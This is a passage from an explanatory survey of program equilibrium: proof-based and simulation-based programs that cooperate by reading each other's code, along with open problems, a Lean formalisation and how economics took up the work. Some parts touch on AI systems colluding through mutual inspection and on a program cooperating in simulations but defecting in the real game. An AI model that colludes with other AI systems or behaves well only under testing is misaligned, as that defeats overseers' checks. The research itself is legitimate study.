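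In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if DIMCID defects, the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true whatever the opponent does. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of this statement, and a proof that DIMCID defects is almost such a proof. Its defection is therefore self-fulfilling, and by the bounded theorem it defects against every opponent once its proof-search limit is high enough. Although its designers meant it to be a cautious cooperator, it then acts exactly like DefectBot.

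The mistake supports the 2022 paper's broader claim that people cannot reliably predict even a single match between short, fully specified programs. Critch and colleagues conclude that such matches are worth studying whether or not the programs are in equilibrium. A designer who cannot predict what a program will do has no good way to choose the best one.

### Programs as institutions

Critch and colleagues intend their programs partly as models of companies and other institutions that can inspect each other's rules. They imagine two institutions that have each adopted the policy "we cooperate once we know that they will". Representatives inspect the other side's policies, culture and staff, and both institutions sign a document predicting that they will cooperate, with the findings attached. Members of both institutions can read the document and check the findings, so each side can tell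 that the other will cooperate and, following its policy, does the same.

Critch and colleagues call this document a cooperative affidavit. Unlike a contract, it adds no penalties and only triggers existing policies. The argument is circular, but the bounded theorem shows that some such arguments are valid. Institutions with CupodBot's policy could reach mutual defection through the same kind of reasoning. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to adopt something like DupocBot's policy before becoming more transparent.

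They connect this to research on self-fulfilling prophecies, such as currency crises that happen because investors expect them. They quote the economist Paul Krugman's warning that it is very hard to tell such crises from ones that would have happened anyway. They give no example of institutions that have used an affidavit. The theorem does not guarantee that one would work, because DupocBot always cooperates once it finds a proof, whereas managers can believe the affidavit and still defect.

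Critch and colleagues also argue that players in a one-shot game need some way of knowing what the others will do before they can settle on a Nash equilibrium. They suggest that players who understand each other this well could often do better by revealing commitments instead. This holds only if the players can also make the commitments binding.

Critch and colleagues also consider whether the results need formal proofs. According to them, a reasoner must be able to represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and refer to those derivations and the computing resources they use. They expect generally intelligent systems to have these abilities. But the bounded theorem also requires the derivations to be reliable and to take few resources to check, and the paper does not show that any learned system meets these conditions.

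### Ten open problems

The 2022 paper poses ten open problems. The last column of this table gives the progress that Duclaux and colleagues reported in November 2026. A dash marks problems they do not address.

| | Problem | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers to itself, without the extra sentence B | – |
| 2 | Find out when a population that contains DupocBots evolves until every program rewards cooperation that is easy to verify | Simulations of related questions |
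| 3 | DupocBot against CupodBot | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |
| 4 | Run two DupocBots on an ordinary computer, using a smarter proof search | – |
| 5 | CupodBot against CIMCIC | Depends on an unsolved question about proof length |
| 6 | DupocBot against DIMCID | Both defect |
| 7 | Extend the bounded theorem to the whole of provability logic | – |
| 8 | Make the 2014 software for modal agents report the proof lengths needed | – |
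| 9 | Construct PrudentBot with a proof limit | Constructed, but some of its matches are unresolved |
| 10 | Construct a program for a game with a third, more harmful action, which aims first for mutual cooperation and then for mutual defection | – |

The result that DIMCID always defects solves the sixth problem. No sound system can prove that DIMCID cooperates, so DupocBot defects against it.

### Swapping C and D

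DupocBot and CupodBot are mirror images, which suggests that they should take opposite actions when they meet. If they do, DupocBot must be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector. Critch and colleagues conjectured this outcome but saw a flaw in the argument. Swapping C and D in the programs does not swap them inside the proof system the programs use. If that system treated the two letters differently, one program might find a proof when the other did not.

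Duclaux and colleagues, whose wider concern is that AI systems able to inspect one another might collude, remove the flaw by adding two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols it contains. Exchanging the two action symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

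Arithmetic refers to a program by its Gödel number, but a number such as 2430 contains no action symbols to exchange. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program by a formula that computes its number from the two action symbols. Exchanging the symbols then turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot.

DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. These sentences are mirror images, so if both programs have the same limit, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, yet CupodBot would defect, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects by default and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates by default and gets 0.

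This holds for every proof limit, unlike the result about two DupocBots, which needs a large one. Each program searches for a proof of a true statement, since CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, but neither statement has a proof within the limit.

### Proving that a search has failed

CupodBot could have proved that DupocBot defects if it could have proved that DupocBot's search fails. This is always possible in principle, because the system can check all of the finitely many strings up to a given length, but the proof may be far longer than CupodBot's limit.

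Duclaux and colleagues use a small program to show that a proof system cannot always confirm a failed proof search within the search's own length limit. The program searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding such a proof would make the program cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound system therefore has no such proof, so the search fails and the program defects. If the system could always confirm a failed search within the same limit, it would have a proof of at most k symbols that the program defects, which is the proof the search failed to find.

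This matters even against an opponent that cooperates. CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's. It cooperates with DupocBot because its search for such a proof fails. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same limit, fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists.

For each number n, the proof system can prove that no proof of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of the shortest proof of this statement grows at least as fast as some small power of n. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether about n symbols are enough. They would be enough if DupocBot's search for a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates succeeded at every large limit.

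They study twelve programs, which form 78 possible pairings, counting each program with its own copy. They settle 69 of these, and the other nine depend on the answer to this question.

The same question affects PrudentBot, which in 2014 needed the stronger system PA+1 to prove that an opponent's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues construct a version with a single proof limit for both of its tests. It exploits CooperateBot, as intended, but if short consistency proofs do not exist, it defects against DupocBot and its own copy. It cooperates with both if its searches find the proofs they need. The 2014 result that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and itself has therefore not yet been established for this version.

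Duclaux and colleagues also used the settled outcomes to simulate populations in which programs that score above average become more common. They started with 1,000 random mixtures of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. When they assumed that DupocBot fails to find proofs in the unresolved pairings, every population ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in all of them. Under the opposite assumption, 959 populations reached full cooperation. The simulations don't lower DupocBot's score for the computation its proofs require, and they leave out PrudentBot, which would exploit the CooperateBots that survive in most of the populations.

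### The proofs in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues checked all these results in Lean 4. An earlier Lean library by A. M. Berns covered the modal agents of 2014, but without limits on proof length. The new formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months, while the human authors designed the definitions and statements. Because Lean checks every proof, readers can accept the proofs without trusting the agents, but they have to check that the ten basic definitions, such as that of proof length, match their intended meaning.

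About 96,000 of the lines show that the system can verify its own proofs with proofs of limited length, and that it can prove this about itself. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the verifying proof is at most a fixed multiple of the original proof's length. The Lean proof establishes a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in that length. The argument still works because it can use B(k) with a limit that is a power of log k instead of √k, and any fixed power of log k eventually falls below k.

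The formalisation proves, at least for this system, that two DupocBots cooperate at every limit above some threshold, which the gap in Critch's proof had left in doubt. It does so without any unproved assumption about the resources needed to check proofs.

### How long the proofs must be

Nobody has calculated that threshold. Some of the arguments in the formalisation rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a proof exists but not how long it is. Even for DupocBot against CooperateBot, Duclaux and colleagues show only that the two cooperate once the limit is large enough.

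The polynomial of degree 16 shows how weak the known guarantees are. If checking a proof of log₂ k symbols took (log₂ k)¹⁶ symbols, the check would fit within a large limit k only if k had at least 33 digits. The actual number of symbols may be much lower, since the polynomial is only an upper limit.

Levine poses the general question as an open problem. If the system has a proof of k symbols that P is true if it is provable, how many symbols might the shortest proof of P need? Levine writes that a polynomial answer with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest limit at which they cooperate. A further question is whether that limit grows only polynomially as the programs get longer.

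A short proof may still be hard to find. The search that Critch and colleagues describe tries every string of characters in alphabetical order. Their code uses 100 characters, which gives 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50 alone. They point out that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs first try the known proof that two DupocBots cooperate, they find it in a fraction of a second. Programs could do the same with other opponents if they had a likely proof to try first.

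The shortcut does not help when no proof exists. Before DupocBot can defect against DefectBot, it must rule out every proof up to its length limit. A practical version would have to give up sooner, and might then defect against some opponents with which DupocBot would cooperate. Instead of running the proof searches, which they call computationally impractical, Duclaux and colleagues prove what each program would do.

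## Simulation in place of proof, 2018 to 2025

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code, which requires no formal logic. The simplest program of this kind copies whatever the simulated opponent does.

```
Copier(opponent's text):
    run the opponent against Copier
    return the action it chooses
```

Copier works well against an opponent that chooses its action without running other programs. When two Copiers play each other, neither ever chooses an action, because each keeps running the other, as Binmore's machines did.

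In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solved this problem with ε-grounded FairBot, a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise behaves like Copier.

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent's text):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        run the opponent against GroundedFairBot
        return the action it chooses
```

Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to looking back one round. The players still play only once, because the earlier rounds are only simulated.

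When two GroundedFairBots meet, each run has a probability ε of ending without starting another. The chance that a chain runs past n simulations is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so both programs halt with probability 1. If ε is 0.01, fewer than one chain in 20,000 gets past a thousand simulations. The last run in the chain returns C, the run before it copies this, and so on back to the start. Both programs therefore always cooperate, even though their random choices are independent.

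A chain has exactly n simulations with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ, so the average number is (1 − ε)/ε. Only one of the two programs needs the coin, so a Copier that meets a GroundedFairBot also halts and cooperates.

### How often a program can cooperate outright

A large ε makes the programs fast but also gives the opponent a chance to defect unpunished. Suppose player 2 submits GroundedFairBot and player 1 submits any other program that halts, which defects with probability q. Player 2's program runs a copy of player 1's program on the same input with new random numbers, so the copy also defects with probability q, independently of what player 1's program actually does. Player 2's program copies that defection unless the coin has already made it cooperate, so it defects with probability d = (1 − ε)q.

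With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, player 1 expects

3(1 − q)(1 − d) + 5q(1 − d) + qd = 3 + 2q − 3d − qd.

Substituting for d gives

3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q².

If ε is at most one third, neither term after the 3 can be positive, so no program does better than cooperating, and two GroundedFairBots are a program equilibrium. If ε is larger than one third, player 1 gains by defecting occasionally, because q² is much smaller than q when q is small. With ε = 0.4, a program that defects one time in six earns about 3.02. A program that always defects gains only when ε exceeds one half, so the limit of one third is due to opponents that randomise.

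The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives it as two thirds for a game in which the payoff for exploiting is 4 instead of 5. Defecting then adds exactly 1 to a player's payoff whatever the other player does, so the q² term disappears and occasional defection is no more tempting than constant defection.

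Unlike FairBot, GroundedFairBot is exploitable, since it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. The table shows what a player gives up by choosing a larger ε.

| ε | Average simulations per program | DefectBot's payoff | GroundedFairBot's payoff against DefectBot | Are two GroundedFairBots in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.04 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.40 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.67 | Yes |
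| 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.60 | 0.60 | No |

Oesterheld also turns strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs. The program plays the strategy's opening move with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and responds to the simulated action as the strategy would. Properties of the strategy carry over to the program, including how far an opponent can exploit it.

The method covers only strategies that respond to the opponent's last action. It excludes two well-known strategies that Oesterheld and the host discuss in a podcast interview (Filan, 2026, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). Grim trigger defects forever after a single defection, so it needs the whole history. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats or changes the player's last action depending on what the opponent did, so it needs both players' last actions.

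### Three or more players

A program that needs more information could run more simulations, but then the chain becomes a tree. Suppose each of three programs simulates both of the others whenever its coin does not end the run. Each run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, which is more than one if ε is below one half. The tree then tends to grow faster than its branches end. The probability h that it ever stops satisfies

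h = ε + (1 − ε)h²,

because either the first run ends immediately or both of the runs it starts must stop. The relevant solution is h = ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the programs finish only about 11 per cent of the time.

Simulating one other player at random avoids this and is enough in some games. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, defecting hurts both other players, so nobody needs to know who defected first. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a game in which it matters who defected first. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can move 3 from player 2 to player 3 or the other way round.

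If player 2 defects, player 2 gains 5. Players 1 and 3 can each take away 3 by defecting in return, so deterring player 2 requires both punishments. But if player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees a defection, player 3 may just be punishing player 2. Taking 3 from player 3 would then reward player 2.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop at the same point. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. The program's time step is how many numbers come before the first one below ε. At time step 0, it plays its opening move. At any later step, it simulates all the programs, including itself, at earlier steps by removing numbers from the front of the list.

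Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.88, 0.04, so the program is at time step 3. It runs all players' programs with the list starting at 0.04 to get their opening moves, then with the list starting at 0.88, and then with the list starting at 0.35. It can then respond to this three-round history, as a player in a repeated game would. The simulated programs cannot detect that numbers have been removed from their lists, so they cannot behave well only in simulations.

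If run literally, this scheme repeats the same simulations many times. At time step 10 of a three-player game, a program would start more than a million simulations, counting nested ones, but only 30 of them are different, one for each program at each earlier step. If the programs store and reuse results, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε. Without storage, it is infinite for small ε, even though the programs halt with probability 1.

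### What shared random numbers achieve

The results depend on whether all the players' programs receive the same list. If they do, and all use the same ε, they are in effect playing one repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, and the last round is the real one. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem for any number of players. It covers every feasible payoff profile that gives each player strictly more than their minimax payoff, including profiles that require the players to coordinate their random choices.

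The proof has to cover programs that also use private random numbers, which other programs cannot reproduce. The equilibrium programs punish any player whose program reads these numbers. They check whether a simulated program reads the memory that holds its private numbers, because no algorithm can always determine whether the numbers affect the program's action. Filan objected that a player might have good reason to keep a choice private, and Oesterheld agreed that the punishment is unnecessary in some games. Their examples include choosing a password.

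Without a shared list, each program simulates the others using its own numbers. Two programs may then see different histories, neither of which has to match what the third player actually does. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14, but only two can do this, and the rest get nothing. One lawyer cannot stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce a split that leaves everyone with 9, whatever the third pirate does.

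Suppose pirate 1's program defects whenever a particular number on its list is below 0.75. All the simulations that another pirate runs in one game use the same number in that position, so running more of them doesn't help. Pirates 2 and 3 therefore each notice the defection with a probability of at most 0.75, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 actually does. Even at that maximum, they both hire lawyers only 9 times in 16. Pirate 1 gets 9 in those cases and an average of 13 in the rest, for an overall average of 10.75. The best alternative punishment, which is for both to defect, still leaves pirate 1 with about 10.66. Pirate 1 therefore gains by defecting, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. It is one with a shared list, because pirates 2 and 3 then see the same defections and can hire lawyers together.

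A folk theorem still holds without shared random numbers if each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only one player's action. Punishments then add up, so the punishers don't need to act at the same moment. The game in which player 1 moves payoffs between the other two has this form, and cooperation is an equilibrium in it if ε is below one sixth.

Other simulating programs can do better in some games. In one example, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Money sent doubles to $6, and player 2 can keep it all or return $4. Player 1 submits a program that simulates player 2's program twice with independent random numbers and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times. If player 2's program is greedy with probability q, player 2 expects

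(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

which is highest when q is zero. With a single check, player 2 would expect (1 − q)(2 + 4q), and a little greed would pay. The double check cannot cause an endless run, because player 2's program simply returns the money without simulating anyone.

Cooper and colleagues also consider all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it. They have to restrict what a program can run its opponent against, since running the opponent against CliqueBot would reveal whether its text matches CliqueBot's. Under this restriction, and if programs cannot threaten to run forever, no such programs can sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared random numbers, though Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can. It is still not known exactly which payoffs simulation can reach in this setting.

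### Private information

Two years earlier, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) had also used shared random numbers to make several simulations stop together. They wanted programs to cooperate when players have private information.

Their example is a dispute between two countries over territory. Country 1 proposes a split without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war. Country 2 could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also find a weak point that country 1 could attack, so country 2 keeps them out. War can then follow even though both sides would prefer a deal based on the facts.

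DiGiovanni and Clifton add devices that reveal a player's type only to players whose own devices will reveal theirs and carry out the agreed actions. Country 2 can then admit the inspectors only if country 1 has committed not to attack. The resulting folk theorem covers all payoffs that are feasible and interim individually rational. Forges's theorem also required that no player gain by pretending to be a different type, but this one doesn't need that requirement because verified disclosures make pretending impossible. The requirement rules out every efficient outcome in some bargaining problems, such as a sale in which the buyer and the seller each privately know what the goods are worth to them.

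The theorem requires players to submit particular devices, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a version of GroundedFairBot that responds to what other programs disclose and do. This version forms only an approximate equilibrium. A player who deviates may gain up to (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of that payoff when ε is 0.01.

Reading such a program's source code might reveal its owner's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies would read each other's code and report only the agreed disclosures and actions. The environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. They acknowledge that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the necessary transparency and powers of commitment at the time.

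### When only one player can simulate

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study a simpler situation in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn the other's actual action before choosing. No regress can arise because the simulated player does not simulate anyone. The simulator always chooses a best reply to what it learns, so it cannot threaten to punish.

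In their main example, Alice considers letting a company's AI system manage her savings of $100,000. If the system is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it is not, the company takes $150,000, including all her savings. She can also walk away, and she does so without simulation. Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to test the system and learn what it will do, without the system being able to react to the test.

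In the new equilibrium, the company cheats 7 per cent of the time. At that rate, trusting the company instead of testing loses Alice an expected 7 per cent of $100,000, or $7,000, which is the price of the test. She tests five times in six, so cheating gets the company $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, the same as it gets for honesty. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Alice walking away is also still an equilibrium.

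If the test became cheaper, the company would cheat less often. At a price of $1,000, it would cheat about 1 per cent of the time. Alice would not test more often, because her testing rate depends only on the company's payoffs.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of games where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player. In other games, the ability to simulate can harm the player who has it, as in their example below, where player 1 is the simulator.

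| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, player 2 does better by playing left whatever player 1 does, so player 1 plays down and gets a payoff of 2. If simulation is subsidised so that player 1 always uses it, player 2 knows that player 1 will reply to the action player 2 chooses. Player 1 would reply to left with down, which gives player 2 a payoff of 1, and to right with up, which gives player 2 a payoff of 2. Player 2 therefore plays right, and player 1's payoff falls from 2 to 1.

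Simulation can even harm both players if cooperation depends on keeping something private. For example, a client can hire a contractor but must hide a key in one of two places. If the contractor does the work, both gain 3. If the contractor looks for the key instead and guesses correctly, the contractor gains 4 and the client loses 10. If the guess is wrong, the contractor loses 10. A client who picks the hiding place at random can safely hire the contractor. But if the contractor can simulate the client without giving up any payoff, the key is no longer hidden, so the client hires nobody and both get nothing.

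### Proof and simulation compared

Programs that use proofs can cooperate with programs that use simulation. Oesterheld showed this in 2022 for FairBot and GroundedFairBot. Let A be the sentence "GroundedFairBot cooperates with FairBot". If A is provable, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does GroundedFairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. The proof system can therefore prove that if A is provable, then A is true, and by Löb's theorem it proves A. FairBot finds this proof, so both programs cooperate.

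Cooperation between CIMCIC and GroundedFairBot can be proved without Löb's theorem. CIMCIC looks for a proof that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's, and this implication follows directly from GroundedFairBot's code. PrudentBot needs a small change because it requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, and GroundedFairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. A version that only requires defection with probability at least θ works if θ is no more than 1 − ε. With these settings and a small enough ε, any two of the four programs cooperate and are in equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. The proofs assume unlimited searches, so they do not show what happens with a particular limit on proof length.

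Which method is faster depends on the opponent. In the interview, Filan called it wasteful for two GroundedFairBots with a small ε to simulate each other so many times, when two FairBots need only one proof of fixed length. Oesterheld replied that a compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the work. Against DefectBot, GroundedFairBot is faster because it needs at most one simulation instead of a full proof search. Its average running time against its own copy is easy to calculate, unlike the proof limit that DupocBot needs.

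Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation mainly because it works with programs that are hard to interpret. It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network's output, but anyone with the network and enough computing power can run it. However, the simulation must give the network the same input as the real game, because a program that can distinguish the two can cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game. For this reason, DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs cannot detect how many levels of simulation they are in. Proofs about a program's behaviour in the real game, when they can be found, avoid this problem.

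A program that uses proofs can also refuse all exploitation, while GroundedFairBot must accept some in order to halt. GroundedFairBot also always cooperates with CooperateBot, which PrudentBot exploits. A simulating program could check for CooperateBot too, but Oesterheld regards such checks as tricks. A program would benefit from knowing whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected, but it cannot learn this by running the opponent against a different program that defects. In a repeated game, a player can find out by defecting once.

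Oesterheld is less sure than Filan that cooperating with CooperateBot is a mistake. A sophisticated player might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a program that checks how its opponents treat CooperateBot. Anyone who exploited CooperateBot would then lose the cooperation of the programs that check. Oesterheld expects few such schemes in actual tournaments, where perhaps 30 per cent of entries would do nothing useful. In those tournaments, Oesterheld would try to exploit the weak entries.

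For games beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma, the results for simulation-based programs are stronger than those for proof-based ones. With shared random numbers, simulation gives a full folk theorem, though the players must agree on the source of the numbers and on ε to get the intended payoffs. If their values of ε differ slightly, the programs still halt, but their play no longer corresponds exactly to a repeated game. Oesterheld told Filan that proof-based programs with shared random numbers could probably achieve a full folk theorem too, but that nobody had published a proof.

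Neither approach has a formal account of the robustness that motivates it. Two CliqueBots, two FairBots and two GroundedFairBots all satisfy the same definition of program equilibrium, which does not depend on how a program treats an opponent with an extra space in its code. When Cooper and colleagues presented their work at an AI conference, a game theorist found it strange that they called some equilibria more robust without a solution concept to define the difference. Oesterheld's explanation is that it is unclear which deviations a program should tolerate. A program that cooperates 95 per cent of the time may deserve some punishment, but game theory does not specify how much.

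## What economics took up, 2014 to 2026

As of late 2026, the clearest evidence that the provability results had influenced economics was a single citation, in a handbook chapter, of a later paper that uses them. Economists continued to study conditional commitments and interacting algorithms between 2014 and 2026, but with other tools.

### Where the papers appeared

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* appeared on the preprint server arXiv in January 2014, under the computer science categories for game theory and logic. A revised version followed in April 2021, but the computer science bibliography dblp lists the paper only as a preprint. The shorter version by LaVictoire and colleagues appeared at a 2014 conference workshop on agents that interact without coordinating beforehand. Critch's theorem on proofs of limited length appeared in a logic journal, and the 2022 paper by Critch,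 Dennis and Russell circulated as a preprint.

In a footnote, Critch and colleagues report that several reviewers of drafts of their 2022 paper thought results about program equilibrium held only for programs written in specially designed languages. Tennenholtz's loop-free language had given them that impression. Critch and colleagues reply that their own theorems hold for any programming language, and that whether this is obvious seems to depend on the reader.

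The earlier papers on program games and contracts appeared in economics journals. The table shows how many citations two online indexes recorded for those papers and for Oesterheld's paper on simulation.

| Paper | Journal | Citations | Index and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz, 2004 | *Games and Economic Behavior* | 20 | MaRDI portal, April 2026 |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2010 | *Games and Economic Behavior* | 44 | EconPapers, March 2025 |
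| Peters and Szentes, 2012 | *Econometrica* | 28 | EconPapers, May 2026 (page dated July 2025) |
| Oesterheld, 2019 | *Theory and Decision* | 1 | MaRDI portal, April 2026 |

The counts from EconPapers and the MaRDI portal are not comparable, because EconPapers covers economics and the portal is a German database of mathematical research. Both also miss citations. The portal's list for Tennenholtz, for example, omits *Robust Cooperation*, whose subtitle is "Program Equilibrium via Provability Logic". The counts are evidence only that economists cited this work steadily but not often, even when it appeared in a leading journal.

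Judging by their titles, about half of the 20 works on the list for Tennenholtz concern standard topics in economic theory, such as first-price auctions, voting agendas, competing mechanisms, commitment and repeated games. Critch's logic paper is the only one whose title refers to Löb's theorem.

### Who cites the provability work

Most later work building on the provability papers comes from AI research. The machine-learning paper *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes Tennenholtz's construction as brittle because it requires exact copies, and cites Critch for the extension to programs with limited resources. It also mentions the contracts of Peters and Szentes as a parallel. Todorov and colleagues presented their work on open-source games at a machine-learning conference in 2026. That same year, Levine introduced FairBot to mathematicians as a natural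 model of how AI agents might deal with one another.

The journal closest to economics is *Theory and Decision*, which published Howard's self-recognising program in 1988 and Oesterheld's paper on GroundedFairBot three decades later. Oesterheld cites Critch's theorem but uses simulation instead of proofs.

Game theorists took some interest in the wider subject of program equilibrium. Writing in the *International Journal of Game Theory* before the provability results appeared, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) ranked it among the most ingenious applications of computer science to game theory and thought its effects might be far-reaching.

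### A handbook chapter on AI agents

Economists took up these ideas most clearly in *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research's handbook on the economics of transformative AI. Hadfield and Koh list open questions for economists about AI agents in markets, firms and legal institutions. In the part on games, they ask what is strategically different about AI agents and whether economists need new equilibrium concepts for them.

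Their first example is that AI agents might read each other's source code, which they discuss in four sentences. They cite Critch, Dennis and Russell for this possibility, Tennenholtz for the concept of program equilibrium and for cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer for later work on simulation. They then turn to agents that choose what to remember and agents whose preferences change.

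The four sentences do not mention proofs or Löb's theorem, and the chapter's reference list includes neither *Robust Cooperation* nor Critch's logic paper. Readers learn that programs can cooperate by reading each other, but not that two differently written programs can do so by proving things about each other. The provability work therefore passes the citation test only weakly, because the chapter cites one paper from that work for the setting and not for the theorem.

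Lack of space may partly explain this. Hadfield and Koh also leave out Kalai and colleagues, although the commitment folk theorem comes from their own discipline. Hadfield and Koh describe the new kinds of commitment as unavailable to humans, whereas Kalai and colleagues had illustrated theirs with divorce lawyers. The omission of the provability results therefore does not show that Hadfield and Koh considered and rejected them.

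### Conditional play without proofs

Economists who studied players that respond to one another mostly avoided both source code and proofs. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (Salcedo, 2012) asked how much cooperation is possible without binding contracts, repetition or side payments. The paper, which Salcedo last revised in 2018, discusses Tennenholtz's programs but deliberately excludes them, on the grounds that a program others can read commits its player between deciding and acting.

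Salcedo relies instead on uncertainty about who moves first. Two suspects hire a lawyer who decides at random which of them meets the prosecutor first. The lawyer advises each suspect to stay silent unless the other has already confessed, and tells them nothing else. A suspect who hears "stay silent" cannot tell whether the other has already met the prosecutor.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a suspect who follows the advice gets 3. A suspect who confesses instead is equally likely to be moving first or second. If he moves first, the other suspect learns of the confession and confesses too, so each gets 1. If he moves second, the other has already stayed silent, so he gets 5. Confessing therefore yields 3 on average, the same as following the advice, so both staying silent is an equilibrium. In general, this equilibrium requires that the gain from exploiting the other player (here 5 − 3 =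 2) be no larger than the loss from moving to mutual defection (here 3 − 1 = 2).

This method does not yield a folk theorem, because only the player who moves first can be punished, and only one player can move first. For example, it cannot support the agreement from Tennenholtz's game that gives player 1 a payoff of 1.5 and player 2 a payoff of 4. In that agreement, player 2 stays silent only half the time. To deter player 2 from confessing more often, the lawyer must send player 2 first in at least half of the cases in which both should stay silent. Player 1 then goes first in at most half of these cases, so on average player 1 loses nothing by confessing in them. In all other cases player 2 confesses anyway, so player 1 gains by confessing too.

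Another approach lets players respond directly to each other's actions. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) define a conditional strategy as a rule that gives a player's action for every combination of the others' actions. Such rules can conflict or leave several outcomes open, as the retailers' price promises did. If exactly one outcome is consistent with all the rules, the players get it. If several are consistent and one is at least as good for every player as each of the others, they get that one. In every other case, they all get the worst payoff in the game.

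Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma promise to match the other's action. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with these promises, and both players prefer cooperation, so they cooperate. A player who switches to unconditional defection gets 1 instead of 3. Bastianello and Ismail use a definition to settle the ambiguity that Rubinstein found in "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates". For FairBot, Löb's theorem settles it, so no one has to compare the two strategies and pick an outcome. In their review of earlier work, Bastianello and Ismail credit Schelling, Tennenholtz, and Kalai and colleagues, and do not mention the provability papers.

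The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass studied "translucent" players, who are partly transparent to each other. Such a player may believe that changing strategy would change the opponent's behavior, which can make cooperation worthwhile. Salcedo notes that a folk theorem holds if these beliefs are unrestricted, and that critics doubt whether some of them are compatible with free will. Critch and colleagues think partial transparency describes human institutions better than full transparency does. But they consider it unrealistic for present-day systems and institutions to assume, as Halpern and Pass do, that players know each other to be rational even in situations that never arise.

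### Pricing algorithms and contracts for AI agents

Economists have studied algorithms that set prices more than programs that read each other. Hadfield and Koh review experiments, beginning with Calvano and co-authors in 2020, in which independent learning algorithms reached prices above the competitive level in repeated games. They also cite evidence of collusion from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017.

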